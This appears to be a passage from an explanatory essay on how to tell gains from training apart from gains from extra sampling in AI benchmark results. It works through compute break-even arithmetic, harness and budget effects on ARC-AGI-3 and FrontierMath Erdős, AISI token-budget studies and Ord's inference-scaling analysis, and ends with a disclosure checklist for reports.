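### Five policies for five answers

A developer can also train a separate policy for each answer the system will sample. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained five policies together and rewarded them for the group's best answer. In the language-model tests, each policy was the same frozen model with its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights. Each policy gave one answer at test time. They compared this system with a single policy, also trained for pass@5, that answered five times.

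| Task | 1 answer, single policy → five policies | 5 answers, single policy → five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4% → 32.5% | 95.5% → 99.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 56.8% → 39.8% | 90.6% → 93.2% |
| Small Sudoku grids | 40.9% → 34.6% | 74.2% → 80.3% |
| School-level maths | 52.1% → 56.6% | 85.5% → 90.4% |

The five policies' average one-answer score was lower than the single policy's on three of the four tasks. The exception, school-level maths, is hard to interpret because the single policy's training collapsed in two of the three runs, and Mahajan and colleagues used its last checkpoint before the collapse.

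On Sudoku, a single adapter solved 38% to 48% of the grids in five attempts, not much more than the 35% it solved in one. Each adapter had become quite repetitive, and most of the variety came from switching between them. Picking an adapter at random for each answer loses some of that variety. If one adapter always solves a problem and the other four never do, using each adapter once always succeeds, while five random picks miss the right adapter about a third of the time. In the experiments, random picking scored below the single policy on three of the four tasks.

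The usual pass@k formula doesn't apply to such a system, because its five answers aren't draws from one policy. If adapter $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Evaluating the system with one answer means choosing an adapter, so the budget is part of what the developer trained. The main results compare two trained systems, so they show the benefit of dividing the budget but not the training effect. Giving the single policy five times as many added weights didn't help it on Sudoku.

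### The number of queries that pays for training

Counting arithmetic operations lets us compare the computation used in training and sampling. For a model with P parameters, generating a token takes about 2P operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6P, because it requires running the model on the token again and then computing how to change each weight. Reinforcement learning generates tokens and trains on them, so it takes about 8P per token.

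If training uses D tokens, it costs 8PD. Suppose it lets one answer replace n answers of L tokens each. Every query then saves 2PL(n − 1) operations, and training pays for itself after

$$Q = \frac{8PD}{2PL(n-1)} = \frac{4D}{L(n-1)}$$

queries. The model's size cancels out. With 10 billion training tokens, 2,000 tokens per answer and one answer replacing eight, the break-even point is

$$Q = \frac{4 \times 10^{10}}{2{,}000 \times 7} \approx 2.9 \text{ million}$$

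Changing one assumption at a time can move this figure a long way.

| Assumption | Break-even queries |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 million |
| The trained model's answers are twice as long | 3.3 million |
| A reward model of the same size must read all eight answers | 1.3 million |
| One answer replaces two instead of eight | 20 million |
| Failed and exploratory runs make the total cost ten times that of the final run | 29 million |

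The equivalent N is the number of answers that training replaces, and it depends on the selector and on the statistic being matched. A developer who knows only that it is between two and eight can't tell whether training breaks even after 3 million queries or 20 million.

Failed runs can use most of the compute. Each training run by Matrenok and colleagues took 320 to 384 GPU-hours, but the whole study took more than 100,000, at least 260 times as much as one run. A study that compares many methods is an extreme case, but developers also rarely get a good model from their first run.

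Counting operations also ignores differences in speed. Before training, Matrenok and colleagues generated 225,000 answers to MATH problems in about half an hour. Their training runs with one new answer per problem handled about 128,000 answers in 10 to 12 hours. If the answers were of similar length, generating the first set took 44% as many operations as a training run but only about 5% as much time. Training operations were therefore roughly ten times slower, which would raise the break-even point from 2.9 million queries to about 28 million when measured in GPU-hours.

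The formula also leaves out the cost of writing training problems and checking answers. A program can check a numerical answer with almost no computation, but running dozens of unit tests on every training answer takes time, and human labels can cost more than the computation. Repeated sampling also requires checking answers, and that work recurs with every query.

The formula may not apply to a model trained to be sampled repeatedly. If the system draws 32 answers both before and after training, training saves no computation, and its purpose is to improve results. A fair test would then compare the trained model with the starting checkpoint when the training budget is used to draw extra answers from that checkpoint.

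### Best-of-N against supervised fine-tuning

The break-even calculation assumes that one answer from the trained model is as good as the answer it replaces. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers doesn't guarantee this, because a small error rate per token adds up over a long answer. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes a fatal mistake on one token in 10,000. The chance that a 2,000-token answer has no fatal mistake is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82%, but for an 8,000-token answer it is only about 45%.

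Best-of-N can still work despite such mistakes if the selector can detect them. More than 99% of the time, at least one of eight attempts at the 8,000-token answer has no fatal mistake. A poor selector removes this advantage, and no selector can supply a solution that none of the eight attempts contains. Fine-tuning can supply one if someone else wrote the examples. In this simple model, selection works better when answers are long and easy to check, and fine-tuning works better when good examples exist but right answers are rare or hard to recognise.

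Fine-tuning can also lower a model's accuracy. When Chow and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on expert solutions to MATH problems in the usual way, its accuracy fell well below the starting checkpoint's. Training on the same kind of data with an objective that allowed for best-of-32 selection improved accuracy. The usual fine-tuning has no break-even point here, because the developer has spent compute on training and still needs extra samples to get back to the original accuracy.

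## Judging claims about models whose weights are closed

Measuring the effect of training requires the checkpoint from before that training, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely offer. Outsiders can usually run only the finished model and some of its predecessors. They can measure the effect of inference by running one model at several inference budgets, since its weights stay fixed. If they instead compare two models at the same budget and with the same harness, the difference in score shows the effect of changing the model.

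The effect of switching to a new release is much broader than a training effect, because the release may differ from the last one in size, data, pretraining and post-training. For example, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If Astra beats an older OpenAI model under identical conditions, the improvement is real, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from alignment training.

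### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much reasoning the model does.

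| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | +35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | +39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | +45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | +59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | +80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | +61.5 |

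The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Training can't explain this difference, because the weights are the same. Extra computation can't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level and used 49% fewer tokens in the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. With the Standard harness, Astra probably spent many tokens working out things it had already worked out.

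Part of the harness's benefit may still come from training, since OpenAI could have trained Astra to use these features. Another model might gain much less from them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra leads by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent lead come from changing Astra's harness and effort level. Measuring Astra's lead with the Provider Adapter would require running Sol with it too.

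### A fixed budget, then more attempts

FrontierMath Erdős asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. A proof checker verifies every solution, so lucky guesses don't count. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt per problem. Each attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours, whichever came first. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations in the agent set-up, which brought the total to five.

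| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model was the same throughout, so the rise from two to five isn't a training effect. But the number of attempts, the spending per attempt and the agent set-up all changed, and Epoch AI doesn't treat the five as a benchmark score.

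A pricing error helps separate these changes. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark's paper, that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so their software calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra solved problem 1 in this run for $405, but they leave that solution out of the score because it went over budget. The later solution to problem 548 cost $363, less than the failed benchmark attempt had cost, so a fresh attempt or a different set-up must have made the difference. Problem 571 is the only one of the five that Astra never solved for less than the first run had allowed.

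Because the budget is in dollars, the score also depends on prices. If OpenAI cut its prices by 26%, the $405 solution would cost just under $300, and Astra would score three out of 68 with the same weights and tokens.

Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost over $220,000 in total. The benchmark run would have cost about $20,000 with the intended limit, but its 65 failed attempts cost about $36,000 at Astra's actual prices. The remaining $180,000 or more paid for solutions to only two more problems, 548 and 571.

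The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Astra failed every completed attempt on 56 problems, with two to five attempts at each. After five failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 45%, and after two it is 78%. The other four models had only one attempt at each problem. A model that could solve each of problems 74 and 126 half the time would miss both and score 0% in a quarter of such runs.

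By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. The page lists benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions separately. Many of the outside solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This total shows how quickly the problems are being solved, but it isn't a success rate for any model.

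### Safety tests at several token budgets

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much of a model's capability a token limit can hide. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), they gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and also used existing data from two cybersecurity tests.

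| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit tested | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

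The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of the token budget at which the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, and that most of this improvement came before the budget reached the usual limits.

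On cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated each model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, as AISI noted in an earlier post.

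Progress also appeared faster with a larger token budget. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months at the smaller budget would be about three months at the larger one.

A score at one token budget doesn't show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it ran out of tokens. AISI's simulated network attack, *The Last Ones*, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. But a test run only at 50 million wouldn't show what an attacker with little money could do. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of scores against budgets, because it covers both poorly funded and well-funded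 attackers.

Even a full curve depends on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, but much less realistic for medical advice.

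The study also compared three generations of models from each of two companies at matched budgets. Newer models solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more reliably. This is strong evidence that the models improved, but it can't show which part of their development caused the improvement.

### Ord's split between training and inference

Some researchers have tried to separate recent gains from training and recent gains from extra sampling using only public data. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. He assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

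Ord fitted a line to the newer model's accuracy at several reasoning lengths, with the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale. He used the line to estimate what the newer model would score with as few tokens as the older one used. He subtracted the older model's actual score from this estimate and calls the difference the RL boost. He credits the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

| | RL boost at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share credited to inference |
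|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares depend on the order of the two changes, for the same reason as in the Sokoban example. Ord's method adds training first and tokens second, which assigns the whole interaction to inference. For the opposite order, we would need to know how much the older model gains from reasoning 30 times as long. If it gained nothing on MATH, all 34 points would come from training in that order. Averaging the two orders would then give 20 points to training and 14 to inference, so inference's share would fall from 82% to 41%.

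Ord says that training taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. But his stronger point is that each answer costs more because it can use up to 30 times as many tokens, whether the gain is credited to training or to longer reasoning.

The starting checkpoint is also a guess. If Anthropic had improved the base model before reinforcement learning (RL), the true gain from RL would be even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models, both now old.

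### How lasting the cost is

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning itself scales poorly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) traces his main estimate to two charts that OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model. A hundred times more inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated the second slope as half the first, so matching the 60-point rise would take $100^2$, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. Using the approximate scores directly gives $100^{60/33}$, or about 4,300, so rounding more than doubles the estimate.

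Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts contain few points. Better training algorithms can also make the slope much steeper. Ord himself raised another weakness of published curves in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. On a logarithmic axis, o1's gains look much like those from brute-force sampling, so readers can't tell from the chart how much better than brute force the model is.

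Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts that the added cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold per year. Overall, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This may overstate the saving in real use, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

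Another reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a larger task. If a model's cost rises from $10 for a one-hour task to $100 for a ten-hour task, the cost is still the same fraction of a person's wages for that work. Progress of this kind can continue without making AI labour less competitive, but increases like $10 to $100 for the same one-hour task can't continue for long.

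AISI's data partly support this distinction. Across its cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks, the number of tokens needed for success grew roughly as the time a person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. But this relationship doesn't show how much of recent progress came from each kind of spending. Redwood Research illustrated its argument with invented data.

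### Progress at a constant price

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results for many models with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring the cost of running the benchmark and then holding it constant.

The GPQA Diamond analysis used models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The log-odds of a right answer rose by 1.30 a year without controlling for price and by 0.68 after controlling for it. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise to 79% and 66% respectively after a year. Roughly half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending. Controlling for price reduced the trend by only about 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on competition maths.

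The result is less clear for record-setting models alone. Controlling for price left their trend on GPQA Diamond unchanged and made it steeper on competition maths, but these samples contained only seven and five models, respectively.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can happen at once if, for example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference. The new best score then costs ten times as much as the old one did.

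This analysis doesn't separate training from sampling either. A benchmark run can cost more because the model writes more tokens or because each token comes from a larger model. Progress at a constant price can come from better training, cheaper hardware or competition between providers. The "half" reported by Gundlach and colleagues therefore measures something different from Ord's 82%, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

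### What a report should disclose

A company could settle much of this without releasing weights by publishing the starting checkpoint's scores at several sampling budgets beside the trained model's. Until then, readers depend on how fully a report describes its tests. Adamczewski and Bloom list five common faults in announcements of AI solutions to open maths problems, four of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Announcements leave out failures, costs and the extent of human help. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and nobody compares different models on the same problems.

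The checklist below covers those faults and the ones in the cases above.

| Item | What to disclose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The number per problem, including failures, and whether it was fixed in advance | Two solutions from one attempt each look comparable to five from many |
| Selector | What picked the answer, how many submissions counted, and any feedback on correctness | Readers mistake coverage for the accuracy a user would get |
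| Tokens | The limit, the average use, the share of attempts cut off, and whether counts include input and hidden reasoning | A lack of tokens looks like a lack of ability |
| Harness | Tools, memory, context management and human help, for every model compared | A change of harness looks like a better model |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and time limits, and how the testers chose them | The best of many settings looks like a typical result |
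| Cost | Total spending, including failures, and the prices on that date | A price cut looks like a gain in ability |
| Uncertainty | The number of problems, confidence intervals and variation between runs | A lead of one or two problems looks like a trend |
| Comparison | The exact version of each model, tested at the same budgets | Readers credit training with gains from sampling |
| Contamination | The training cutoff, and when solutions became public | Recall looks like problem-solving |
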